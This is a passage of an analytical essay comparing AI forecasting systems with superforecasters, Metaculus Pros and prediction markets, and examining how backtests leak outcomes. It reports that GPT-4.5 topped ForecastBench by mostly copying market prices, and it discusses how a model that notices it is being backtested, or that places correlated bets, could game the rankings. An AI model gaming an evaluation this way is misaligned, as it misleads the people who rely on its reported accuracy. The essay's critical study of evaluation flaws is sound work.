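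In the spring, the bots did best on numeric questions, such as the price of gasoline, scoring +3.47, compared with −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice ones. A year earlier they had been far behind on all three. Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures, since only nine of the shared questions were multiple-choice. Still, the figures suggest that adding numeric questions to ForecastBench, as Good Judgment would like, might not help the humans.

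### Why single Pros still outrank single bots

Although the two teams are nearly level, the humans look much better in Metaculus's individual rankings. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Wilson reports that by the summer four did, and that Pros held six of the top ten places.

Much of the reason is probably that averaging helps the bots more than it helps the Pros. Taking the median reduces the effect of mistakes that the members don't share, such as one bot misreading a resolution rule and another missing a news story. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. The Pros could read one another's forecasts and arguments, so they had already corrected some of their mistakes before anyone took a median. A Pro who had misread a rule would have seen nine colleagues with different numbers and checked again.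 This improves each Pro's own score, so taking the team median improves on it less.

If this is right, the individual ranking compares a bot working alone with a human who has nine expert colleagues. Metaculus could test this by having some Pros forecast alone, or by letting the bots read one another's forecasts. Sharing forecasts might not help the bots much, because the combined forecast of many bots is not always accurate. All 274 bots combined scored −12.08 in the summer, far worse than the top ten.

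Missed questions also explain some of the ranking. Metaculus ranks forecasters by total score so that a bot can't win by getting lucky on a handful of questions. Preseen-Chestnut, one of two bots in the spring's top ten from the forecasting company Preseen, answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions and came 15th. Its average score of 23.16 would have put it fifth, among the Pros, but that placing is uncertain because the interval around the average runs from 11.22 to 35.10.

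The gaps between individuals are small compared with the noise. The top Pro averaged 25.30 points in the spring and the top bot by total score averaged 20.49, but their intervals overlapped. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because a longer list of individuals makes it more likely that luck has put someone in the wrong place. Still, nine out of ten is hard to attribute to luck alone, and it gave some reason in early 2026 to prefer a Pro when choosing a single forecaster.

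### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest on about fifty questions, such as who will win the elections in Nepal. Metaculus says bots may compete against humans but can't win prizes. In spring 2026, humans took first and second place and Preseen's system came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats this as a statistical tie, given how much luck a single season involves.

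AI was doing even better partway through the summer season. On August 20, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two humans with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville. The fall Cup has no final result yet because it runs until January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

De Neufville aptly compares such results to exhibition matches, because anyone can enter the Cup, people put in very different amounts of effort, and they lose points for questions they don't answer. For example, one of Metaculus's own simple bots, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news search, ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring. That put it in the top 3%, but most of the people it beat had hardly taken part. Against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle.

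This complaint applies less to the top of the table, since nobody gets there without answering most of the questions. The problem there is that fifty questions are too few. The Pros answer about twice as many in a bot tournament, and even those tournaments can't show whether the Pros or the bots forecast better. With more than a thousand people entering the Cup, a few are bound to do well by luck. The Cup is decent evidence that the best AI systems belong among the leading human forecasters, but it can't show which of them is best.

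### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's main objection to the ForecastBench result is that it compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed set of forecasts from superforecasters, who it says "left the track two years ago". It also objects that the superforecasters worked without its usual teamwork and updating, and cites randomized trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Those trials were part of the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that Good Judgment grew out of.

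The first of two complaints is about measurement. The superforecasters and the newest systems have no questions in common, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, so the institute has to compare them indirectly. On dataset questions, it does this through other models. Some models answered the same questions as the superforecasters in 2024, later models answered the same questions as those models, and so on up to the present. Each link adds some error. Three links, each with an independent standard error of 0.004 Brier points (an invented figure), would give the whole chain a standard error of about 0.007, which is large relative to the disputed lead of 0.017 at the start of 2026.

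The chain could also be biased, because the regression behind it gives each forecaster one fixed level of skill. A model without a search tool gets worse at forecasting as its training data age, so a 2024 model that still answers questions in 2025 is less accurate than it used to be. A newer model that beats it easily will be rated too highly, and so will every forecaster further up the chain.

On market questions, the method instead compares superforecasters and AI systems through the market price. If the superforecasters beat the 2024 prices by some margin and an AI system beats the 2026 prices by the same margin, the method rates them equal. This is fair only if prices were about equally accurate in both years. The method understates how good AI is if markets have become more accurate since 2024, and overstates it if the newer questions come from thinly traded markets with less accurate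 prices. It is hard to tell which way the total error goes, so a new round with superforecasters would be more useful than any refinement of the statistics.

The second complaint is that ForecastBench has never compared AI with superforecasters who work as they normally do, which is the only contest Good Judgment would accept. People also have better tools than they did in 2024. In one experiment with 991 participants, a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. A superforecaster who uses AI for research in 2026 may well forecast better than the same person did in July 2024. It is debatable whether AI-assisted forecasts still count as human, but a client would hire a forecaster who works this way.

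The Metaculus tournaments best address both complaints, because the Pros answer the same questions as the bots, read one another's arguments, and can be compared with the bots without a chain of statistics. The Pros led by a large margin in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 they led by 1.25 points and then 0.26. When Good Judgment cited these tournaments in its favour in July, it said the Pros had led every time "by a large margin", which is accurate only for the earlier years. The frozen baseline is a flaw in ForecastBench, but correcting it would probably not restore a large human lead.

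Superforecasters working in teams could still have a small lead over AI. Metaculus's Pros are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters, and exchanging comments for three days is different from working as a team for months. Good Judgment says it has not found AI to match its forecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

### Crowds, single systems and lucky winners

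A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 announcement argued that its comparison of AI with superforecasters was unfair to AI. The superforecasters' score comes from the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one of its members. The reader thought it would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

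This was a good point about the plain models that then filled the leaderboard. A plain model that matched the median of 39 superforecasters would probably have been better than most of the 39. The point applies less well to later systems, which also combine several forecasts. Bastani and colleagues describe how xAI's entry made eight forecasts for each question and averaged them. Cassi's system wrote its own sub-questions and search queries, collected forecasts from two different models, and had another model weigh the reasoning before it produced a final number. It also compared its answer with the market price and reconsidered if the two were far apart, so it is harder to say how much of its score comes from its own forecasting.

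Eight runs of one model are less independent than eight people, since they have the same training and tend to share the same blind spots. Still, there is no reason to limit AI to one attempt, because asking a model the same question eight times costs very little compared with asking eight superforecasters. The sensible comparison for somebody deciding which forecast to buy is between the best that each side can deliver for a given budget. Comparing one model run with one person is a better test of whether the model reasons as well as a person, but neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus has a clean version of that test.

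The large number of entries also makes it more likely that some system will rank above the superforecasters by luck. ForecastBench has ranked more than 500 forecasters, most of them models or variations on the same model, and attention goes to the ones at the top. If twenty systems were each worse than the superforecasters by one standard error of the measured gap, each would have about a 16% chance of ranking above them by luck. If the systems' luck were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 97%. Real entries answer the same questions and share much of their luck, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 16%.

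The p-value of 0.41 for Cassi needs some discounting, as does the first AI lead on market questions, because the institute calculated the p-value for the system that happened to score best. Picking the top system and testing it on the same questions makes it look better than it is. Metaculus avoids this by picking its bot team on one set of questions and testing it on another. ForecastBench can do much the same by waiting for new questions to resolve. If Cassi's position in July was partly luck, it should fall as they do.

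This worry is weaker for dataset questions, where 17 entries passed the superforecasters, so a single lucky entry can't account for the result. The 17 results are not independent, though, because some entries came from the same company and all answered the same questions.

### "No significant difference" and "equal"

Alexander cited ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup for his November claim that AI equals or beats top humans. But neither the institute's July announcement nor Metaculus's summer result, which came out twelve days after his essay, shows that AI beats the best humans. The summer result's p-value of 0.935 means that if the two sides were exactly equal, luck would produce a gap of at least this size 93.5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equal.

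A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it has too few questions to detect one. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots in Metaculus's series scored −8.9, with an interval that just included zero, so their difference from the Pros was not significant. That result did not show that the bots had caught up, and the Pros won the next two tournaments by 17.7 and 20.03 points. Metaculus likewise warned against reading its spring result as a tie.

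To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. On yes-or-no questions, a gap of 5 points is a difference of about 5% in the probability given to the actual outcome. If the limit is 5 points, the spring interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, just fits, but the summer interval does not, even though the summer score was closer to zero. Neither interval fits within a limit of 3 points.

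Pooling the two seasons, weighted by precision, gives an average of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. A human lead as large as the one seen in 2025 is therefore very unlikely, as is a large AI lead. Either side could still have a small advantage, but most people who use forecasts would not notice it on any one question.

Determining which side has that small advantage would take about 1,300 shared questions, enough to narrow the interval to plus or minus one point given the spread of scores in the spring. At around a hundred questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, Metaculus would need a little over four years to collect them, and by then the bots from the first tournaments would be long out of date.

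## How much of the score comes from market prices

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the top model on ForecastBench's market questions, although several newer models had joined the leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute had included the market price in the prompt for each question, and it found that GPT-4.5 ranked first by mostly repeating that price. Over 122 questions, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices and a median difference from them of half a percentage point. On 26 questions, its forecast matched the price exactly.

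Prediction markets are usually accurate, so the shortcut produced a good score but showed very little about GPT-4.5's own forecasting. Good Judgment later complained that the institute didn't mention the problem in its July 2026 parity announcement.

The human forecasters also saw market prices. The institute builds each question set ten days before forecasts are due and records the market price that day. According to *The Copier Line*, all 90 market questions in the human survey came with this price, and superforecasters used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

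### Scoring against the market

For each market question, ForecastBench takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the question's difficulty, which is the squared error of the market price on the due date. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt. In its public explanation, the Forecasting Research Institute also bases difficulty on the market's Brier score, but doesn't give the date of the price. The institute told Dominus, the forum user who wrote *The Copier Line*, that systems on the tournament board can use tools and that the latest price is therefore a suitable standard for them.

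A forecast equal to the due-date price therefore gets an adjusted score of zero, whatever the outcome. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get a negative score only by being more accurate than the market.

Suppose a question asks whether two countries will sign a trade deal by the end of the year. The price is 40% when the institute builds the question set and falls to 30% by the due date. The difficulty is 0.30² = 0.09 if there is no deal and 0.70² = 0.49 if there is one.

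| Forecaster | Forecast | Adjusted score if no deal | Adjusted score if deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the due-date price | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the price in the prompt | 40% | +0.07 | −0.13 |
| Thinks a deal is less likely | 20% | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | +0.16 | −0.24 |

On a single question, an old price or even an uninformed guess of 50% can beat the market by luck, but over many questions the luck averages out. If 30% was the right probability, the forecaster who repeated the old price would average 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = +0.01, and so would the one who said 20%. Only a forecaster who knows something not reflected in the market price can expect to average below zero.

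ForecastBench turns the average into a published score by adding back the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converting the sum to the Brier Index. The superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, so their sum is 0.0596 and their Index is 75.6. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, has an adjusted score of −0.0220 and an Index of 76.6. Both results match the leaderboard, which is good evidence that Dominus understood the scoring.

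The institute chose this method so that nobody could rank above the market without outperforming it. In its simulations, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Scores once depended even more on market prices. In conference slides, ForecastBench (2025) describes scoring each market question against the crowd's forecast until the question resolved, so anyone who agreed with the crowd scored well in the meantime. Dominus avoided this problem by counting only resolved questions.

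### What a forecaster gets for repeating the price

Under the same formula, simply repeating the due-date price would earn an Index of 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and less accurate. On 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both prices, the prompt price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price had 0.0767. Repeating the prompt price would therefore earn about 70.9.

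| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Due-date price, repeated | 72.3 |
| Price in the prompt, repeated | 70.9 |
| Institute's baseline models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Institute's baseline models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

A forecaster who knew nothing could copy the market price in the prompt and get roughly four fifths of the way from the score for always answering 50% to the superforecasters' score. The superforecasters would have got much of the way there without the price, so this doesn't show that four fifths of their score comes from it. But because copying the price does so well, a respectable score on market questions is weak evidence of skill, and the useful information is in the last few points.

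Dominus argues that 70.9 is the more relevant standard because nobody saw the due-date price. That standard is probably too lenient for the AI systems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, teams download the questions on the day forecasts are due, so a system with a web browser can look up that day's price. For these systems 72.3 is the safer standard, and Cassi's system still scores about four points above it.

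Most entries reach neither line. *The Copier Line* covers 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, and 442 of them were significantly less accurate than the due-date price. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, using a method that limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged results to 5%.

The figure of 442 is less bad for AI than it sounds. The entries go back to 2024 and include many models that nobody would use today. They also had to beat a price ten days newer than the one in the institute's prompts, so a model that copied the price from its prompt could end up among the 442. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 scored above the older price's 70.9, while 34 scored above the newer price's 72.3.

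A forecaster could add something to the market price and still fail a correction for 527 tests, which demands very strong evidence from each one. Tested alone, the superforecasters beat the due-date price with a p-value of 0.017, and Cassi's system beat it with a p-value of 0.004. Dominus argues that testing these two alone is fair because other people had already singled them out.

That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, their raw Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. The argument is weaker for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out because it came top. Cassi's true lead over the market is likely smaller than the measured one, though it would be surprising if it were zero.

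The mix of questions could also distort the score. About half of all market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. The average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a forecaster who happened to get more of those questions would look better. Dominus estimated that this effect moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

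### What the price is worth to a model

The last two rows of the table come from something close to an experiment, in which the institute runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. The models did better with the price in 29 of 30 such comparisons, and the median gain was 15.7 points. They barely beat a constant forecast of 50% without the price, and even with it they scored below the price itself, so on average their changes to the price made the forecast worse.

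The baseline models had no search tool and no news, and many are now old. The experiment shows that market prices were nearly the only useful information they had, which may not be true of the leading systems. A system that can read the news can get most of the information in the price from other sources, so hiding the price would lower its score much less.

Prices also make progress look slower than it is. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the best models were improving by 0.015 Brier points a year on market questions when most of them could see the price, and by 0.036 when they couldn't. When both copy the market, a weak model scores nearly as well as a strong one, so showing models the price hides much of the difference between them.

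### Resemblance and copying

Several anonymous systems near the top of the leaderboard make forecasts very close to market prices. *The Copier Line* reports that 67% of the forecasts from an entry named red-lizard, and 58% of those from one named blue-turtle, were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus doesn't call this copying, because the teams haven't published their prompts and a forecaster can match the market without looking at it.

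One reason is that good forecasters tend to agree. Two people who study the same evidence well will give similar probabilities, and the better they are, the closer those probabilities will be. The many questions with extreme prices add to this agreement, because a sensible forecaster and the market will both give something near 1% to an event that almost certainly won't happen.

Forecasts that exactly match the market price are more suspicious, particularly when the price isn't a round number, such as 37%. The best test is to hide or alter the price and see whether the forecast changes, but only the team that runs a system can do that. Researchers can also keep prices out of the evidence from the start, as FABench does before comparing its models with Polymarket.

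A sensible forecaster whose only aim is an accurate number should start from the market price, and Cassi's system openly does. The problem is treating the score as evidence about questions that have no market. A company asking whether its own product will sell, for example, has no market price to give the system.

### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026, Good Judgment described a *Financial Times* backtest that compared an AI system with financial markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, starting with the November 2024 meeting. Market prices tied to these decisions are among the most closely watched in the world.

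The AI was about as accurate as the market, as one would expect if it were repeating market prices. Its explanations support that reading. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices as its starting points. Such explanations don't always reveal what produced a model's answer, but they are more direct evidence than a correlation. The newspaper concluded that the AI lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

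In September 2025 the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. The Fed did cut, so the superforecasters scored better, but this is weak evidence that they are better forecasters. A 92% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.006, where 0 is perfect. Being certain therefore improved their score very little, and it would have worsened their score far more if the Fed had not cut.

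The superforecasters' longer record is more persuasive. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports the newspaper's finding that superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024–2025, and Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as saying they also beat the market in 2023. This shows that it was possible to improve on the market prices and that the AI failed to do so. But the Fed normally decides on rates only eight times a year, so the AI test covers about fourteen decisions, most of them widely expected. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the superforecasters' forecasts.

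### Beating the market early and losing late

A larger test suggests that AI can sometimes improve on prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that takes its questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. Every model gets the same news articles and current prices, then forecasts at several times before the event. By October 2025 the benchmark had 1,367 resolved events, about three quarters of them in sport.

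Several leading models were more accurate than the market when the event was still far away. The market overtook them as the event approached, and it was the most accurate of all in the final hours. The models could see the market prices, but copying them can't fully explain the early lead. The models must have moved away from the price in the right direction more often than in the wrong one, or moved further when they were right.

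The late reversal probably reflects a difference in information more than in reasoning. Some Kalshi markets stay open during a match, so traders can see a goal and change the price within seconds, while a model has only the articles collected for it earlier. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts from the last three hours for this reason. On the rest, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.006, so they were effectively level. The other four models the paper highlights were slightly or clearly worse than the market.

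The time of the comparison can therefore determine whether AI or the market scores better. Using forecasts made a few hours before an event favors the market, while using earlier ones is more favorable to AI. Most of these events were games, so the results are weak evidence that AI's early advantage extends to markets that stay open for years.

### Trading profits

Making money is in one way a better test than a good Brier score, because it requires an advantage over the market, or luck. A trader who only repeats the market price has no reason to buy or sell, and would lose money to fees by trading anyway.

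Yang and colleagues simulated a one-dollar bet on every question, on whichever side a model thought was better value. The best model, GPT-5, got back 94 cents per dollar, while betting on the market's own probabilities returned 90 cents. The simulation is a harsh test because it requires a bet even when the model and the market nearly agree. Real traders would skip most of those bets and save their money for large disagreements.

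Companies report much better results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander writes that Preseen's founder said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by the market's overall movement, and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believed both companies but acknowledged that the stock returns could be luck.

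Luck is a poor explanation for the Kalshi story if the account is accurate and nobody added money along the way. Fair bets leave a gambler's expected wealth unchanged, so the chance of turning $35 into $2 million through fair bets is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. But many people trade on Kalshi, and those who lose their stake don't present their results at conferences. The stock result is easier to get by chance, because one portfolio over less than a year amounts to a handful of independent bets at most.

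Even real profits don't measure forecasting accuracy very well. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and the true probability is 55%. A forecaster who says 95% is badly wrong but buys the contract and earns 10% on average. Another who says 49% is nearly right but bets on the other side and loses 10% on average. Profits also depend on how much a trader stakes, whether it finds markets that few others are watching, and how quickly it reacts to news. A program that reads an announcement ten seconds before everyone else can make a lot of money without being any good at predicting the announcement.

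A complete list of trades, with times, prices and stakes, would let outsiders separate these explanations and check whether the company ran other accounts that lost money. Alexander's essay gives only the totals, which came from founders who were selling forecasts. His stories are therefore a reason to look for an AI advantage over markets, but they are weaker evidence than a public leaderboard that also lists the losers.

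## Scoring sooner with past questions and simulated worlds

On leaderboards and in trading records, a forecast earns no score until its question resolves. This wait, the resolution lag, is long compared with the working life of an AI model. A new system needs 50 days to reach ForecastBench's main board. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) note in *Fake Date Tests* that the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a popular site for comparing language models, rarely includes a model more than two months old. A system may therefore get its first reliable score just as its developer is replacing its model.

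The lag also slows development. A developer who tests one change at a time, on questions that take two months to resolve, can learn from only six experiments a year. Running experiments in parallel helps, but then none can build on another's results. Training a model on outcomes is even harder because it requires repeated rounds of feedback on many forecasts. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical with live questions. Even the earliest ten-year forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024, so nobody can score them before 2034.

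### Why the first answers mislead

For many questions, scoring only those that have resolved so far gives badly wrong results. Suppose 1,200 questions each ask whether some event will happen within a year, and each event has a 1% chance of happening in any given month. About 12 of the questions resolve in the first month, all of them Yes, because none can resolve No until the year ends.

The true probability of each event over the whole year is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%. Compare a forecaster who gives that number every time with an alarmist who always says 90%:

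| Time of scoring | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Brier score, 11.4% forecast | Brier score, 90% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of month 1 | 12 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| End of month 6 | 70 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| After the deadline | 136 | 1,064 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The alarmist's score looks nearly perfect until the last day of the year, when it turns out to be terrible. Adding more questions doesn't reduce the bias, which is the same with 12 resolved questions as with 70. The bias is reversed for questions that can resolve early only as No, such as whether a prime minister will stay in office all year. In a set that mixes both kinds of question, the two biases may not cancel out.

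The evaluator can avoid the problem by using scheduled dates to choose which questions to score, since outcomes can't influence those dates. This works for ForecastBench's dataset questions because each is about a fixed day, but many market questions can resolve early. For example, the question about banana exports before 2035 can resolve early only if the Cavendish falls below half of world exports, so it can enter the scores early only as a Yes. ForecastBench used to score open questions against the crowd's current forecast, which avoided this bias but rewarded agreement with the crowd. Comparing every forecaster with the market price on the same questions reduces the bias, but a forecaster who tends to go above the market still gains from each early Yes.

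Statisticians call a similar bias the forecaster's dilemma. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out that the public often judges forecasts only after a disaster, so forecasters benefit from always predicting one. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison because they had not warned the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

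Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated numbers that average zero. One forecaster knows everything knowable in advance about each number. An "extremist" knows just as much but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Across all the numbers, the first forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist has 6.96. Among only the highest 5% of the numbers, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

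The safe way to sort forecasts is by the probability the forecaster gave, because the forecaster chose it without knowing the outcome. For example, an evaluator can collect all the 90% forecasts and count how many came true. Scoring only the forecasts for events that happened favors forecasters who give high probabilities. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating forecasts by outcome is enough to bias an evaluation.

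### How answers leak into a backtest

A backtest avoids the wait, but only if the evaluator can hide everything that happened after the chosen date, which is hard.

A model may have read about the outcome of a past question during training. Companies publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, but they mean it as a guide for users. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. In an ordinary chat, it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. The model could have guessed, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Still, the paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Only the model's release date is a firm limit on what its training data can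 contain.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work reliably. One of Eliseev and Seleznev's prompts gives a model the American growth, inflation and interest rates of spring 2005, forbids it to use any other knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the interest rate a year ahead. To test for leakage, they keep the figures and the cutoff but change the stated current date to one far beyond the model's release. A model that follows the instructions should give the same forecasts both times, and none of the models they tested did. This doesn't prove that a model used the real interest rate from its training data, since even a model that follows the instructions might give less weight to evidence from the 1990s when the stated date is much later. But it isn't safe to assume that the model would have made the same forecasts in 2005. Training a model only on text from before the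 chosen date is a cleaner solution, but much more expensive.

Eliseev and Seleznev also describe a subtler problem. Even a model that no longer retains the outcome may retain a lot of information about the surrounding years, such as what officials were saying and how policies worked. It won't have that background for next year, so its backtest score can overstate how well it will forecast future events.

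Search engines can also leak later information when users ask only for pages from before a given date, because a page can keep its old date while its contents change. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, with the date filter set to the day each question opened. An AI judge then read up to about 100 pages per question and rated how much they revealed about the outcome. With Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had a page that directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

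For example, one question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The answer appeared in a missile database from 2017 that its owners had kept updating, and in a list of related articles next to a story from 2016. Another page, marked as last updated in 2020, mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by leaving something out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so it was easy to infer that there had been none by 2024.

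To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with only clean pages, almost the same as its 0.244 with no pages. With only the pages that leaked badly, its score improved to 0.108. An ordinary backtest would show a smaller improvement, because it would include questions without a leak and mix the leaking pages with dozens of clean ones. But even a quarter of that effect would be about twice the 0.017 gap between superforecasters and the best AI system at the start of 2026.

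Leaks are less common for recent dates, since the pages have had less time to change. About 46% of Google's pages contained later information when the cutoff fell in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it fell in 2025, which is still too much. Tao and colleagues recorded search results for open questions in September 2026, then reran some of the searches with date filters on after the questions had resolved. The new results all but stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of 60 questions, depending on the search service. These rates are slightly too high, because the AI judge also flagged 10% of the questions in the original results, recorded before the questions resolved. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 on the results recorded live. On filtered results from the service that leaked most, it scored 0.080, far better than the market price ever did in their benchmark.

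The order of search results can leak later information even after every page containing such information is removed, because a search engine ranks old pages using what it has learned since. *Pitfalls* reports that a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A model that sees those pages at the top of the list gets a hint about what will matter, even if each page is old.

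The choice of questions can also reveal the answers, as with the time traveler's question about alien life. This is the early-resolution bias again, except that a model that recognizes it is in a backtest can exploit it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' 2024 dataset and at least 10% of those in another. Evaluators can avoid it by keeping only questions for which they could by now have confirmed either answer.

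Questions that an AI writes from news reports have a different flaw. They can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset is whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October, so a reader can guess that the answer is yes. Simple classifiers that can't forecast anything got more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right by picking up on such clues.

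### FABench and its safeguards

Wang and colleagues designed FABench to close these leaks. They posed its 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, and had recorded the outcomes by mid-September. AI agents wrote 254 and the other 33 came from Polymarket. The horizons run from two days to six months, with a median of 62 days. Many questions concern scheduled announcements, with a threshold set by a fixed rule. One is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. Because the rule always takes the previous figure, nobody can choose a threshold to suit the outcome.

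The models can search two sources. One is an archive of about 20 million English news pages that a web crawler saved before July 1, and 684 Wikipedia articles in their last version before that date. The archive can't contain later news, and it ranks results by word counts from its own pages, so later events can't affect the order either. The other source is a live web search, which reaches company, regulator and industry pages that the archive lacks. A separate AI model, which is given neither the question nor the answer, reviews each live page and withholds it if it contains later information or if its timing remains unclear. In another backtest, *Agentic Time Machine*, the filter is given the answer. It once withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched what happened.

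The model that reviews pages for FABench withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Wang and colleagues had it recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning effort, and it found later information in only 14 that it had previously allowed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the same model did both reviews and could have missed the same things twice.

Searching raised the Brier Index of all eight models, by 3.4 points on average. The archive alone produced about four fifths of this gain, which is the best evidence that the gain is real. The gain depended mostly on how much a model read. Moonshot's Kimi K3 opened between six and seven pages per question and gained 5.8 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 opened less than one page per question and gained 2.4.

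Leakage through training is harder to rule out. Seven of the eight models came out after July 1, so the test doesn't meet the strict standard of using only events after a model's release. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the training cutoff for Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves almost no gap before July 1. Wang and colleagues point out that the best model had an Index of only 55.0 without search. Forecasting 62% for every question, the share that resolved Yes, would have scored 51.5, so the models can't have known many of the outcomes. But knowing a few could still affect the ranking, because a model that knew 14 of the 287 answers with certainty would gain about one point, roughly the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

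Some of the AI question writers for geopolitics, sports, culture, health and weather could search the open web, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes were visible when some questions were written. This could affect up to 77 questions, and the design was supposed to prevent this kind of after-the-fact choice.

All the questions also share one forecast date, so a single surprise can affect many of them. *Pitfalls* describes how a system could exploit this. In September 2024, a forecaster answering many questions about American politics in 2025 could have assumed that one side would win the election and based every answer on that. Half the time it would have beaten every honest forecaster. If many systems are tested on one date, the winner may just have made the right bet. Testing each system on several dates would expose this, and Wang and colleagues plan to add more dates.

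The models' research is on record, so FABench can show where forecasts go wrong. On 41 questions, the models on average did worse than a constant 50% forecast without searching but better with it. On 11 questions, searching had the opposite effect, and on another 76 they did worse than 50% either way. One question asked whether India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by September 15. The launch did not happen by then, and with the archive alone, no model had given it more than a 40% chance. With web search, four models raised their forecasts to between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a launch window that had circulated on social media, although the head of the program had more recently said that the launch would come at the end of the year or later.

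Searching helped least in geopolitics, where scores fell slightly on average. Wang and colleagues suspect the coverage was mostly commentary and rival predictions. The result fits Good Judgment's view that AI struggles when it lacks data, but with only 15 geopolitics questions, it could easily be due to chance.

### Parity with the market, and three tests that disagree

On 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, six of FABench's eight models with search scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market price. Without search, all eight scored below it. The price is from about a minute before July 1, so the market and the models had access to the same public information.

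Three other backtests use markets. Ye and colleagues made Hindcast, and a different team made Forecast-Dojo. The table also includes Bench to the Future, FutureSearch's series of backtests.

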